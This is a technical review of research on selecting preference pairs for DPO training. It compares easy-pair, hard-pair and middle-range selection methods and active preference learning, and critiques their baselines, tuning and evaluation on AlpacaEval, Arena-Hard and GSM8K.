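In the most careful test of the idea, Gao and colleagues took Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B after instruction tuning and trained each in three ways: on all pairs in random order (ordinary DPO), on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easy pairs in random order. They did this on UltraFeedback, where "easy" meant the lowest 50% of losses, and on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a smaller and cleaner dataset, where it meant the lowest 60%. They trained for one epoch and repeated each run with three seeds. The reward model ArmoRM then compared the models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts.

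On both datasets, all four models did better when trained on only the easy pairs. Including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate on UltraFeedback by 9.4 points, according to the paper's summary figure. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult pairs.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the headline comparison because Gao and colleagues used whichever of five learning rates worked best for ordinary DPO, and a different rate might have suited the easy pairs better. The tuning has a small gap. For Llama on UltraFeedback, the best rate was the highest they tried, so an even higher one might have improved the baseline. They also kept beta at 0.01 throughout. Still, poor tuning of the baseline is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

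The selected pairs are never compared with a random half of the pool. They are compared only with the whole pool or with another training method, so nothing controls for the smaller number of updates, which matters at a beta as low as 0.01. The omission is odd because Gao and colleagues had already trained the six reference models on random halves with ordinary DPO, and only needed to evaluate them.

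Two results suggest that a random half would not have closed the gap. In three of Deng and colleagues' four Llama settings, a random tenth did clearly worse than the full set, so less training was not an advantage in itself. When Gao and colleagues trained Mistral on Argilla's pairs from easy to hard, changing the learning rate neither prevented nor delayed the drop in win rate. If the model had simply trained for too long, a lower rate should have delayed the drop. Neither result replaces the control, though, because the first comes from a different beta and a much smaller subset, and the second from a single model on the smaller dataset.

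### Too hard, or mislabeled?

Removing hard pairs could help simply because many of them are mislabeled. Gao and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of Argilla's pairs. Mistral's win rate still dropped when training reached those pairs, and the researchers conclude that label noise is not the main cause.

The label-flipping test can only rule out that most of the difficult pairs' labels are wrong. If 30% are wrong, flipping every label corrects those and makes the other 70% wrong, so the model trains on worse data than before, even if the original errors caused all the harm. The paper also reports this test on the dataset it describes as high-quality, while the drop in performance was larger on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabeled pairs.

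A more selective correction on UltraFeedback is better evidence for their view. They flipped only the labels that ArmoRM disputed, and DPO's AlpacaEval 2 scores rose by less than a point for both Mistral and Llama. But if the two responses in a disputed pair are about equally good, the model learns nothing useful from either label, and only removing the pair helps. *When Data is the Algorithm* did find gains from removing disputed pairs.

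The examples in the paper's appendix only partly support the idea that difficult pairs are beyond the model's skill. In the easiest Argilla pairs, a plain answer is chosen over one full of giggling and bouncing. Pairs of medium difficulty include a long addition and a translation from Japanese into Filipino, both correctly labeled, and these fit the idea. One of the hardest pairs starts with a request to punctuate a sentence. The rejected response does only that, while the chosen one goes on to describe the coastline of Alaska. In another of the hardest pairs, a gushing "Oh my gosh!" reply is chosen over a one-word answer. A model that has learned from the easy pairs to avoid this style will get such a pair wrong, and a larger model might too. Gao and colleagues describe the hardest examples as "likely mislabeled", unusual in style or conceptually complex. The appendix has only three examples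 at each level, too few to show how common each kind is.

Their other argument for capacity comes from model size. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Argilla's pairs from easy to hard, with ten runs per size, and fitted a parabola to the win rates to find the best stopping point. It came after 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. One would expect this result if larger models can learn from harder pairs, but also if they are better at ignoring bad labels, so it doesn't show which is the cause.

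Whatever the explanation, if the best share of pairs to keep grows with model size, selection has less to offer large models. Deng and colleagues' length-controlled gain almost disappeared on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Three sizes from one model family are too few to extrapolate from, but neither paper gives a reason to expect gains of this size in a much larger model.

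### Where "9 to 16 points" comes from

The published paper's abstract reports an improvement over DPO of "9-16% in win rates". The supporting benchmark table covers two models trained on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Each cell below lists the length-controlled win rate, then the raw win rate. The last row comes from a different paper. WPO is a DPO variant that gives more weight to pairs the model itself would be likely to write.

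| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.4 / 6.2 | 6.2 / 4.6 |
| DPO, full set, as Gao and colleagues list it | 15.1 / 12.5 | 18.2 / 15.5 |
| WPO, full set | 24.4 / 23.7 | 23.1 / 22.2 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 / 28.9 | 24.9 / 25.3 |
| Selective DPO with LoRA | 25.4 / 27.4 | 21.1 / 18.3 |
| DPO, full set, in *WPO* | 20.6 / 18.6 | not tested |

Selective DPO's raw scores are higher than the listed DPO scores by 16.4 points for Mistral and 9.8 for Llama, which is the range in the abstract. The length-controlled gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points. "7 to 12 points" would have been a better headline, because judges favor long answers and Gao and colleagues list a tendency towards longer responses among the method's limitations. The difference between raw and length-controlled results was even sharper in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, where Pang, Zhu and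 colleagues (2026) compared Selective DPO with their own method. Selective DPO's raw win rate was higher than DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was slightly lower.

Gao and colleagues also borrowed the DPO scores, along with most other rows of their table, from Meng and colleagues. Borrowing saves a lot of computation, and Meng and colleagues had tuned DPO carefully, but the DPO and Selective DPO scores therefore come from different laboratories. Gao and colleagues ran a separate search for Selective DPO over five learning rates, from $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$. The best for both models was $10^{-6}$, the highest value that Meng and colleagues had tried for DPO.

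For Mistral, even the starting point seems to differ. Meng and colleagues describe doing the instruction tuning themselves, while Gao and colleagues started from a public checkpoint. *WPO* (2024) is a closer match because it reports ordinary DPO from the same public checkpoint, on the same dataset, with the same beta, batch size and number of epochs. Over five seeds, DPO averaged 20.6 length-controlled (standard deviation 0.7) and 18.6 raw (standard deviation 1.0). Against this baseline, the gain from Selective DPO shrinks from 12.0 to 6.5 points length-controlled, and from 16.4 to 10.3 raw. Tuning could well make the baseline stronger still, since *WPO* used ready-made settings for Mistral and did not search for a better learning rate.

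Gao and colleagues report exactly the same Mistral scores for WPO as *WPO* does, so they apparently drew on its table, which also includes the higher DPO score. Assembling a comparison from several papers is risky because, although each result may be honest, the reader sees the newest method next to whichever baseline score was copied.

In their defense, Gao and colleagues also report two modified versions of DPO on Mistral, one with flipped labels and one with smoothed labels (which treat each label as only probably right). Both scored within a point of the borrowed DPO row, so perhaps ordinary DPO would have done no better if they had run it themselves. But they give no learning rates for these two runs, so it is hard to know how much effort went into them.

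The Llama result looks firmer. Gao and colleagues started from the checkpoint that Meng and colleagues had released, and Deng and colleagues' full-set scores for the same base model came close to the borrowed ones. The table's LoRA row casts some doubt on the result, though. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for training by adjusting only a small set of added weights. For their LoRA runs, Gao and colleagues used the learning rates that had worked best for ordinary DPO. Mistral kept most of its gain, but Llama's lead over the borrowed DPO row fell to about 3 points on both measures. LoRA itself may have caused the drop, and a LoRA run on the full set under the same judge would have shown whether it did.

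Selective DPO also did well against newer training methods. It beat WPO by 2 to 5 points on these two models. On Gemma and Qwen, Gao and colleagues compared it with both WPO and SimPO, a DPO variant introduced by Meng and colleagues, and tuned the learning rate for all three methods. Selective DPO had the highest raw win rates, while its length-controlled win rates were about the same as the others' or slightly lower. That is a respectable result for plain DPO on half the data, but the comparison left out plain DPO on all the data, so it gives little evidence of how much selection helped.

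### Choosing the subset size on the test prompts

Gao and colleagues settled on keeping 50% of UltraFeedback after the four-model experiment, which used the same 805 prompts as the benchmark table.

Choosing this way can inflate a score through luck. Suppose five subset sizes are all equally good, with a true win rate of 25, and chance moves each measured score with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the five will then measure about 26.2 on average. If the researcher compares that run with a single run on the full set, selection will appear to gain more than a point even though it has no effect. With a standard deviation of 2, about what *WPO* found for its own method's raw win rate on Mistral, the false gain averages 2.3 points.

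This kind of luck probably contributed little to the headline result. Gao and colleagues chose the share using a different judge and LoRA training, then trained new models for the benchmark, so a lucky seed would not have carried over. However, a chance fit between the subset and the benchmark's prompts can carry over. If the selected half of the pool happens to suit these 805 prompts, it will suit them in the next run too.

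Results on benchmarks that weren't used to choose the share of pairs to keep are somewhat reassuring. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical prompts, Selective DPO beat the borrowed DPO scores by 6.6 points with Mistral and 8.2 with Llama. Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length, and the baseline has the same weakness as before, but a subset that suited only the AlpacaEval prompts would be unlikely to gain this much on Arena-Hard. It would be cleaner to choose the share using some prompts and report scores only on the others.

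### The drop in math scores

Tuning on a chat benchmark also carries a risk that testing on more chat prompts would not reveal. The table shows the same four models' accuracy on GSM8K math problems.

| Model | Before DPO | DPO, full set | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.4 | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.9 | 44.4 | 43.7 |

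Mistral lost 10 points from ordinary DPO and another 16 from selection. Gao and colleagues report this loss and give two explanations. Math problems are common among the difficult pairs, so removing those pairs removes much of the math. GSM8K also requires the final number in a fixed format, and they found that the model often reached the right answer but gave it in a conversational style, which counts as wrong. They don't report how many answers failed for that reason alone.

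A variant that kept 60% of the pool instead of 50% scored 28.6 on GSM8K, a gain of 14 points that recovered most of the loss relative to ordinary DPO. The extra 10% is only about 6,000 pairs, and few of them can be math problems because the dataset is general chat. The gain therefore looks more like a change in how the model presents its answers than a recovery of arithmetic ability, but confirming this would require counting correct answers regardless of format.

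All four models scored lower on GSM8K after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO, although Gemma's difference of less than a point could easily be chance. Gao and colleagues cite Gemma to suggest that larger models avoid the problem, but size is a doubtful explanation because the models range only from 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen, which is no larger than Mistral, lost about 2 points relative to DPO, while the larger Llama lost 6.

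The 60% version also had the highest average of any Mistral version on the paper's six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. It scored 62.1, compared with 60.5 for ordinary DPO and 58.4 for the 50% version. Based on these tests, the best choice would have been to keep 60% of the pool, rather than the 50% that did best on the AlpacaEval prompts.

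## Easy pairs or hard pairs: contradictory findings

BeeS and Selective DPO both favor pairs with large implicit margins. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin instead recommend pairs with small margins. They report that training on the tenth of a dataset with the smallest margins usually works better than training on all of it. But when Deng and colleagues trained models on small-margin pairs, the models ended up worse than before training.

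Part of the confusion is that "hard" can mean two things. A pair can be hard because its two responses are about equally good, which gives a margin near zero, or because its label contradicts what the scoring model has learned, which gives a strongly negative margin. Most of the evidence suggests that near-zero pairs are somewhat less useful than average and that strongly negative pairs do harm. The results of Qi and colleagues are the main exception, but their subsets beat random ones by only about a point.

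### Opposite ends of the same scale

Qi and colleagues compute implicit margins with two models: LLaMA3-iterative-DPO-final, an 8-billion-parameter model that has already had preference training, and the instruction-tuned model it came from. They sort the pairs by margin, keep the lowest tenth and train a different model on it. They describe these pairs as boundary cases, on which the scoring model is unsure. But according to a footnote, they rank by numerical value rather than absolute value, so a margin of −5 counts as harder than a margin of 0.

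This detail could change the makeup of the whole subset. If the scoring model's ordering matches the label on fewer than 90% of the pairs, more than a tenth of the pool has a negative margin, and so does every pair in the subset. A 90% match would be high on noisy data. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, a reward model matched only about 75% of UltraFeedback's labels. Qi and colleagues describe the length of the selected pairs and their overlap with other methods' choices, but not how many have negative margins.

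Deng and colleagues tested near-zero and strongly negative pairs separately in their preliminary comparison of 2,000-pair subsets. They drew the near-zero subsets at random from pairs with margins between −1 and 1. The table gives the win rates.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 34.0 | 70.3 | 61.5 |
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
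| Explicit margin near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative implicit margin | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Most negative explicit margin | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |

Near-zero pairs improved the model on every dataset, but by 3 to 10 points less than random pairs did. The smallest of these gaps could be due to chance, since the TL;DR and HH tests used only 400 prompts each, but random pairs did better in all six comparisons. The most negative pairs scored roughly 15 to 57 points below random pairs.

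The two papers report opposite effects on UltraFeedback, the only dataset in both experiments. Training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins made Deng and colleagues' model much worse, while training on Qi and colleagues' hardest tenth raised a different model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 2.6 to 18.4.

### Large gradients and noisy labels

Qi and colleagues defend hard pairs by looking at how strongly each pair changes the model. Writing $m$ for the implicit margin, the size of the DPO gradient for one pair is

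$$\left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta}\right\| = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\left\|\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}\right\|.$$

The middle factor shrinks as the margin grows, from 0.5 when $\beta m$ is 0 to 0.12 when $\beta m$ is 2, so a model learns little from a pair it already orders confidently. They add that a margin of zero means maximum uncertainty about which response is better, so there is the most information to gain.

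Qi and colleagues place the largest gradient at a margin of zero, but only by assuming that the data contain no negative margins. The factor keeps rising below zero, reaching 0.88 when $\beta m$ is −2. Their selection rule keeps negative margins, so it favors the pairs that most contradict the scoring model. If such a pair has the wrong label, a large gradient means that the model being trained learns the mistake quickly. The argument that uncertain pairs carry more information has a similar weakness, because the result of a coin toss is also maximally uncertain and memorizing it is useless.

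The margin in the formula also depends on which model computes it. When DPO begins, the model in training is identical to its reference model, so every pair has an implicit margin of zero and a middle factor of 0.5. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, ran into this problem and switched to SimPO's implicit reward, which needs no reference model. Qi and colleagues take their margins from another model that has finished training, so the formula describes that model's gradients rather than those of the model being trained.

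The rival argument is that pairs with wide margins are less prone to label noise, because their labels are less likely to be flipped. This explains the harm from strongly negative pairs well, but it is a weaker argument against near-zero pairs, because a correctly labeled close pair still carries some information about what people prefer.

The noise argument is also strongest when labeling errors are random. If a reward model has a systematic fault, some of its widest margins will be mistakes. Huang and colleagues give an example where the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the language model's implicit reward scored the right answer 5.5 points higher. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports another limit to wide margins. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt gave worse results as the number of sampled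 responses grew.

### How large was the gain from hard pairs?

Qi and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 8B on four preference datasets: SHP (385,000 pairs labeled by people), Skywork (77,000), UltraFeedback (61,000) and RLHFlow (100,000). OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, then the raw win rate. "SDPO" is their name for Selective DPO.

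| Training data | SHP | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.57 / 2.16 | 2.57 / 2.16 | 2.57 / 2.16 | 2.57 / 2.16 |
| Smallest-margin tenth | 17.92 / 16.74 | 20.56 / 19.38 | 18.41 / 19.52 | 19.85 / 19.44 |
| Full set | 17.84 / 16.52 | 18.13 / 17.54 | 18.44 / 16.82 | 18.74 / 17.93 |
| Random tenth | 16.58 / 15.49 | 19.60 / 18.57 | 17.53 / 17.49 | 18.57 / 18.13 |
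| "SDPO" tenth | 16.58 / 15.96 | 17.46 / 18.56 | 16.69 / 15.74 | 18.09 / 17.83 |

(One passage in the paper defines the win rate as the share of wins against the full-set model. That can't be what the table shows, or the full set would score about 50 against itself.)

Training on the tenth of pairs with the smallest margins beat training on the full set in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.08 to 2.70 points, and trailed by 0.03 in the other. The paper gives no error bars and mentions no repeat runs with other seeds. If scores vary between seeds about as much as they did for DPO in *WPO*, the two SHP gaps are indistinguishable from noise, but the largest gaps on Skywork and UltraFeedback could well be real.

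The full set was also a weak baseline, since its average score over the eight cells was 17.7, the same as the random tenth's. The smallest-margin tenth beat the random tenth in every cell, by 0.8 to 2.0 points and by 1.2 on average. For comparison, training on a random tenth raised the scores by about 15 points. The two win rates on each dataset come from the same answers, so the eight cells amount to four comparisons. This evidence is encouraging but modest, because a method no better than random would win all four about one time in sixteen.

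Qi and colleagues also trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on the selected pairs and tested them on RewardBench. The selected tenth beat a random tenth in total score on all four datasets, but lost to the full set on three. They write that the selected tenth beat the full set in over 67.5% of cases, but in their table it does so in 11 of 20 cells (55%).

An experiment in their appendix fits the label-noise explanation better than their own. A reward model trained on the hardest 5% of SHP scored only 62.8%, while one trained on the hardest 10% scored 70.6%. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the lower score, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and a model trained on their selected tenth of UltraFeedback, only 6,000 pairs, scored 73.3%. The SHP pairs with the very lowest margins may well include many wrong labels, and the pairs just above them may be more useful.

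### What a baseline row can prove

The scores in the "SDPO" row are below random selection in six cells, equal to it in one and above it in one. If the row tested the original Selective DPO method faithfully, this would be a failed replication in a new setting.

The SDPO row in Qi and colleagues' comparison probably doesn't measure the method that Gao and colleagues published. Qi and colleagues describe SDPO as preferring pairs with "large policy margin and low reward model uncertainty", but the published method uses no reward model to choose pairs. It also keeps half of UltraFeedback, while Qi and colleagues kept a tenth for every selection method. Either their description is wrong or they ran something else, and in both cases a reader can't tell what the row measures.

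Even if the row tested the rival method faithfully, a poor result would be weak evidence that the method fails. Researchers usually put more effort into their own method than into its rivals, and they have little reason to investigate when a rival does badly. They rarely check that their version of the rival reproduces its published result in the original setting. This comparison also uses the same subset size for every method, which suits the new one because it worked best with 10 to 15% of the data, according to the paper's appendix. The other two selectors in the comparison, ZIP and DiverseEvol, come from instruction tuning, and Qi and colleagues had to adapt them. ZIP matched random selection on average, and DiverseEvol did slightly worse. Perhaps none of these rival methods works on preference data, or perhaps Qi and colleagues didn't put enough effort into them.

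The "SDPO" row doesn't even give a consistent verdict. In the reward-model experiments, it beat random selection on all four datasets.

A good result for an older method is more persuasive when it comes from researchers proposing a competing one, because they have no incentive to favor the older method. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a result for the method of Huang and colleagues, which scores each pair by its absolute explicit margin minus its absolute implicit margin. This keeps pairs that a reward model separates clearly but the language model does not. With DPO on two 8-billion-parameter models and four benchmarks, the method beat training on the full set in all eight comparisons, by 0.9 to 7.3 points, and random selection by 4.0 to 7.9. In one comparison it also beat Zhang and colleagues'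 own method.

### Easier pairs with reliable labels

Mislabeling is hard to separate from difficulty in real datasets. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to isolate difficulty by treating a reward model's scores as the truth. They counted a pair as hard if its two responses had similar scores. They compared easy and hard pairs in reward modeling, DPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. Easier pairs consistently gave better results, especially with smaller base models, and the advantage persisted with noise added to the reward estimates. Training on the easiest fifth of the data often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

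If the oracle's scores also determine which response counts as chosen, no label can be wrong, so mislabeling can't explain why hard pairs do worse. That would support Gao and colleagues, who argue that hard pairs can hurt even when their labels are right. But the chosen response always scores higher in this setup, so there are no negative margins and it can't be used to test whether strongly negative pairs are harmful. If the oracle also grades the finished models, easy pairs have a built-in advantage because they show most clearly what it scores highly. The abstract, listed on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

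Two other groups reached similar conclusions without an oracle. Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the gap between an LLM's ratings of the two responses, then trained on 5,000 pairs from each group with ordinary DPO. Training on pairs with wider gaps gave higher scores on both AlpacaEval 2 measures. Lin et al. found in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that filtering for large reward differences improved reward models, and they report that the same holds for DPO.

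### The case for the middle

Zhang and colleagues think both extremes are bad. They estimate the influence of a training pair by comparing its gradient with the gradient on a separate validation set. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the pair should also reduce the validation loss. They computed this influence for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with two models of about a billion parameters or less, split the pairs into thirds, and continued training on each third.

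When the models trained on the lowest-influence third, the loss on 300 test pairs rose and the average margin fell below zero, so the models were learning the wrong preferences. With the highest third, the loss fell at first and then rose, because the models widened the margins of a few pairs while reducing those of many others. Only the middle third brought steady improvement. Influence also correlated fairly strongly with the implicit margin (about 0.67 for the Llama model), which suggests that pairs with the smallest implicit margins are harmful and those with the largest carry a risk of overfitting.

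The paper's practical method keeps pairs that fall in the middle range of both the implicit margin and a second, loss-based score. On Llama-3.1-8B, it kept 64% of the data and beat the full set by an average of 8.8 points over four benchmarks. (The paper's figure of 11.42% for this model is a relative improvement.) It beat a random subset of the same size by 11.5 points. The scores are win rates against the instruction-tuned starting model, so they aren't comparable with the AlpacaEval 2 scores above.

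This seems to contradict BeeS. The difference may be because Zhang and colleagues scored pairs the model had already trained on, so a very wide margin could just mean that the model had memorized the pair. BeeS largely avoids this problem because its scoring model was trained on only 2,000 pairs.

Huang and colleagues provide the best argument for hard pairs, because they keep pairs with an implicit margin near zero only when a reward model is confident about the label. Their score uses the absolute value of the implicit margin. When they used the signed margin instead, which favors strongly negative pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the labels of the selected pairs much less often. With the absolute value, their 40% subsets beat random ones by 2.5 and 6.2 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 for the two models they tried, mostly training with SimPO. Pairs that are hard for the model can evidently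 be valuable if a separate signal supports their labels.

### Hard prompts are a different question

The claim that hard examples are best also appears in reinforcement learning, but there "hard" means that the model seldom answers the prompt correctly. In GRPO, a model answers each prompt several times and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found that the hardest prompts gave the largest gains, in some configurations more than 30 points above those from easy prompts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that medium prompts worked best for three math models, and that training only on hard ones lowered average scores by 1 to 11 points.

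The two results conflict less than they appear to. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* recommends prompts that the model struggles with but sometimes solves, whereas the hard group in the other study contained prompts that stayed unsolved. If every answer to a prompt is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from it. A model with a 2% chance of solving a prompt will fail all of eight attempts 85% of the time. Neither result is evidence for keeping preference pairs with negative margins, where the label may be wrong.

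### What could explain the disagreement

The two experiments on small and negative implicit margins differ in almost everything except the score.

| | Study that found harm | Study that found gains |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | 3B, trained on 2,000 pairs from the pool | 8B, with extensive earlier preference training |
| Target model | Llama-3.2-3B | Tülu 3 8B |
| Subset size | 2,000 pairs | about 6,000 to 38,000 pairs |
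| Datasets | TL;DR, HH, UltraFeedback | SHP, Skywork, UltraFeedback, RLHFlow |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Extreme margins | removed before selection | no removal described |

The most plausible cause of the contradiction is the scoring model. Deng and colleagues trained their scoring model on a sample of the pool, so a strongly negative margin marks a pair that contradicts the pool's usual preferences. Qi and colleagues used a model trained elsewhere, and Lambert and colleagues showed that the accuracy of implicit rewards can be close to chance on unfamiliar data. If that happened in Qi and colleagues' study, the "hardest" tenth would be closer to a random tenth, which would explain why it did no harm and gained so little.

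Qi and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the selection on Skywork with three different scoring models. The resulting reward models scored 74.9 to 75.9%, compared with 71.9% for random selection, so the ranking is not pure noise. But they didn't train any of the scoring models on the pool in question, so the test doesn't cover the most important difference, which is whether the scoring model was trained on that pool.

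The target model could also help explain the disagreement, since Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs helped smaller models most. Both papers rank pairs by signed margin, so the sign can't explain the disagreement by itself, but the same ranking would do much less harm on a dataset with few negative margins. A different judge seems unlikely to turn a loss of more than 20 points into a gain.

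An experiment that crosses both scoring models with both target models, on UltraFeedback and Skywork, could settle most of this. Each pairing of target model and dataset would need a random subset of 6,000 pairs, plus three subsets of the same size chosen by each scoring model, one with the widest margins, one with margins near zero and one with the most negative margins. With three seeds for each of the 28 combinations, that is 84 runs. Deng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on all of UltraFeedback for two epochs in about nine hours on four A100 GPUs, so 84 runs on a tenth of the data would take roughly 300 GPU-hours, not counting evaluation. Searching over three learning rates would triple that. One judge should score all the answers, and a second should check them.

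If the most negative pairs did harm only when the scoring model came from the pool, the choice of scoring model would explain the conflict. If they harmed only the smaller target, capacity would be the better explanation. Another useful test would be to train on the most negative pairs with their labels flipped. If that clearly improved the results, it would show that many of the original labels were wrong. If neither the original nor the flipped labels helped, the responses were probably too similar to teach much.

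A much easier first check would be to count the negative margins in the tenth of UltraFeedback that Qi and colleagues kept. Anyone could do this, because they have released their code and data. If there are few negative margins, the two papers tested different kinds of pairs and may both be right.

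## Active preference learning against random choice in online DPO

The methods discussed so far choose among pairs that already have labels, so they can save only training time. If the pairs are unlabeled, good selection could also reduce labeling, which is often the larger expense. Active preference learning tries to pick the pairs most worth labeling during training. In its first test, on models with under a billion parameters, it reached a given win rate with fewer labels. A 2026 test on newer models found no reliable benefit, and random choice often did better.

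### Choosing pairs before anyone has labeled them

Active preference learning is often combined with online DPO, in which the model being trained generates the responses. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the standard version: the current model samples two responses to a prompt, an LLM picks the better one, and the model trains on that pair with the DPO loss. This resembles the iterative DPO that Deng and colleagues tried, but with much shorter rounds. Selection has a different purpose here. According to *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025), it saves human labor when the responses have not yet been labeled, and computation when they have.

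Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) proposed two scores in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. One is the entropy of the model's answers to a prompt, estimated from $N$ sampled responses:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y^{n} \mid x)$$

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. It also tends to be higher for prompts with long answers, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens.

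The other score is the absolute value of the implicit margin between two responses, because the margin's sign is unknown until the labeler chooses one. Muldrew and colleagues keep the pairs with the widest margins. They reason that the model will be confidently wrong about some of these pairs, and that DPO makes its largest corrections there.

This argument depends on how often the model is wrong. Take the gradient weights from the previous section, 0.88 for a pair ordered wrongly by a scaled margin of 2 and 0.12 for one ordered correctly by as much. If the model is right about 70% of such pairs, their average weight is 0.35, which is less than the 0.5 for a pair it can't order at all. Wide margins give a larger average weight only if the model is wrong more than half the time. (The weight is only one part of the gradient, and two very different responses can make the other part larger.)

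In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) recommend nearly the opposite, which is to label pairs where it is still unclear which response is better. For example, if a reward model estimates one pair's margin at 2 to 6 and another's at −0.5 to 1, the second pair is more worth labeling, because the first estimate, though less precise, already settles which response is better. Their experiments tested reward models rather than DPO, so they don't show which pairs DPO learns most from.

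### The original claim

Muldrew and colleagues tested their scores on two tasks. A GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters completed movie reviews in a positive tone, and a Pythia model with 805 million parameters summarized Reddit posts. In each round, GPT-4 labeled 128 new pairs, and the model trained again from its starting weights on all the labels so far. GPT-4 also judged the results on 1,024 test prompts, comparing the reviews with the starting model's and the summaries with human-written ones. The table gives average win rates over nine seeds.

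| Task | Labels | Random | Widest margins | High entropy, then widest margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 128 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Movie reviews | 256 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Movie reviews | 512 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Movie reviews | 768 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Summaries | 128 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 256 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Summaries | 384 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
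| Summaries | 512 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Muldrew and colleagues summarized these results as an average gain of 1 to 6%. The near-tie at 128 labels is expected, because every implicit margin is zero before training starts. The later gains look real. The 6-point lead at 256 movie-review labels is more than six times its standard error, and on the summaries, 256 labels chosen by margin did as well as 512 random ones. Entropy alone barely beat random choice, so they recommended using the margin alone. With nine seeds, this is better evidence than most of the single-run comparisons in earlier sections.

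However, the lead on movie reviews shrank from 6 points to 2 as labels accumulated. The main experiments were also only partly online, since the model restarted from its original weights each round. Margin selection also did better in a small trial without restarts, run on movie reviews with three seeds.

### Twenty-seven comparisons on newer models

Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more broadly in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B with online DPO on harmlessness and helpfulness prompts from Anthropic's HH dataset and general instructions from UltraFeedback. Active selection chose the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the widest implicit margins. Random selection was given the same number of labels.

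The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, through the stronger reward models Beaver and Skywork, to three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. Each judge labeled the training pairs and then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. Oh and colleagues also measured the change in the model's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether it had lost general ability.

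These rows show the range of results, as means and standard deviations over three seeds. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Prompts | Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.851 ± 0.012 | 0.664 ± 0.010 | 0.48 ± 0.30 | 0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 0.549 ± 0.199 | 0.759 ± 0.202 | −9.55 ± 15.90 | 0.06 ± 0.36 |
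| Harmlessness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.609 ± 0.032 | 0.615 ± 0.017 | 1.18 ± 0.14 | 0.29 ± 0.84 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.979 ± 0.013 | 0.967 ± 0.014 | −5.33 ± 1.50 | −2.07 ± 0.87 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.925 ± 0.027 | 0.720 ± 0.019 | −1.56 ± 4.68 | −0.36 ± 0.23 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.547 ± 0.001 | 0.490 ± 0.009 | 0.09 ± 0.10 | 0.05 ± 0.03 |
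| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.807 ± 0.020 | 0.439 ± 0.341 | 1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
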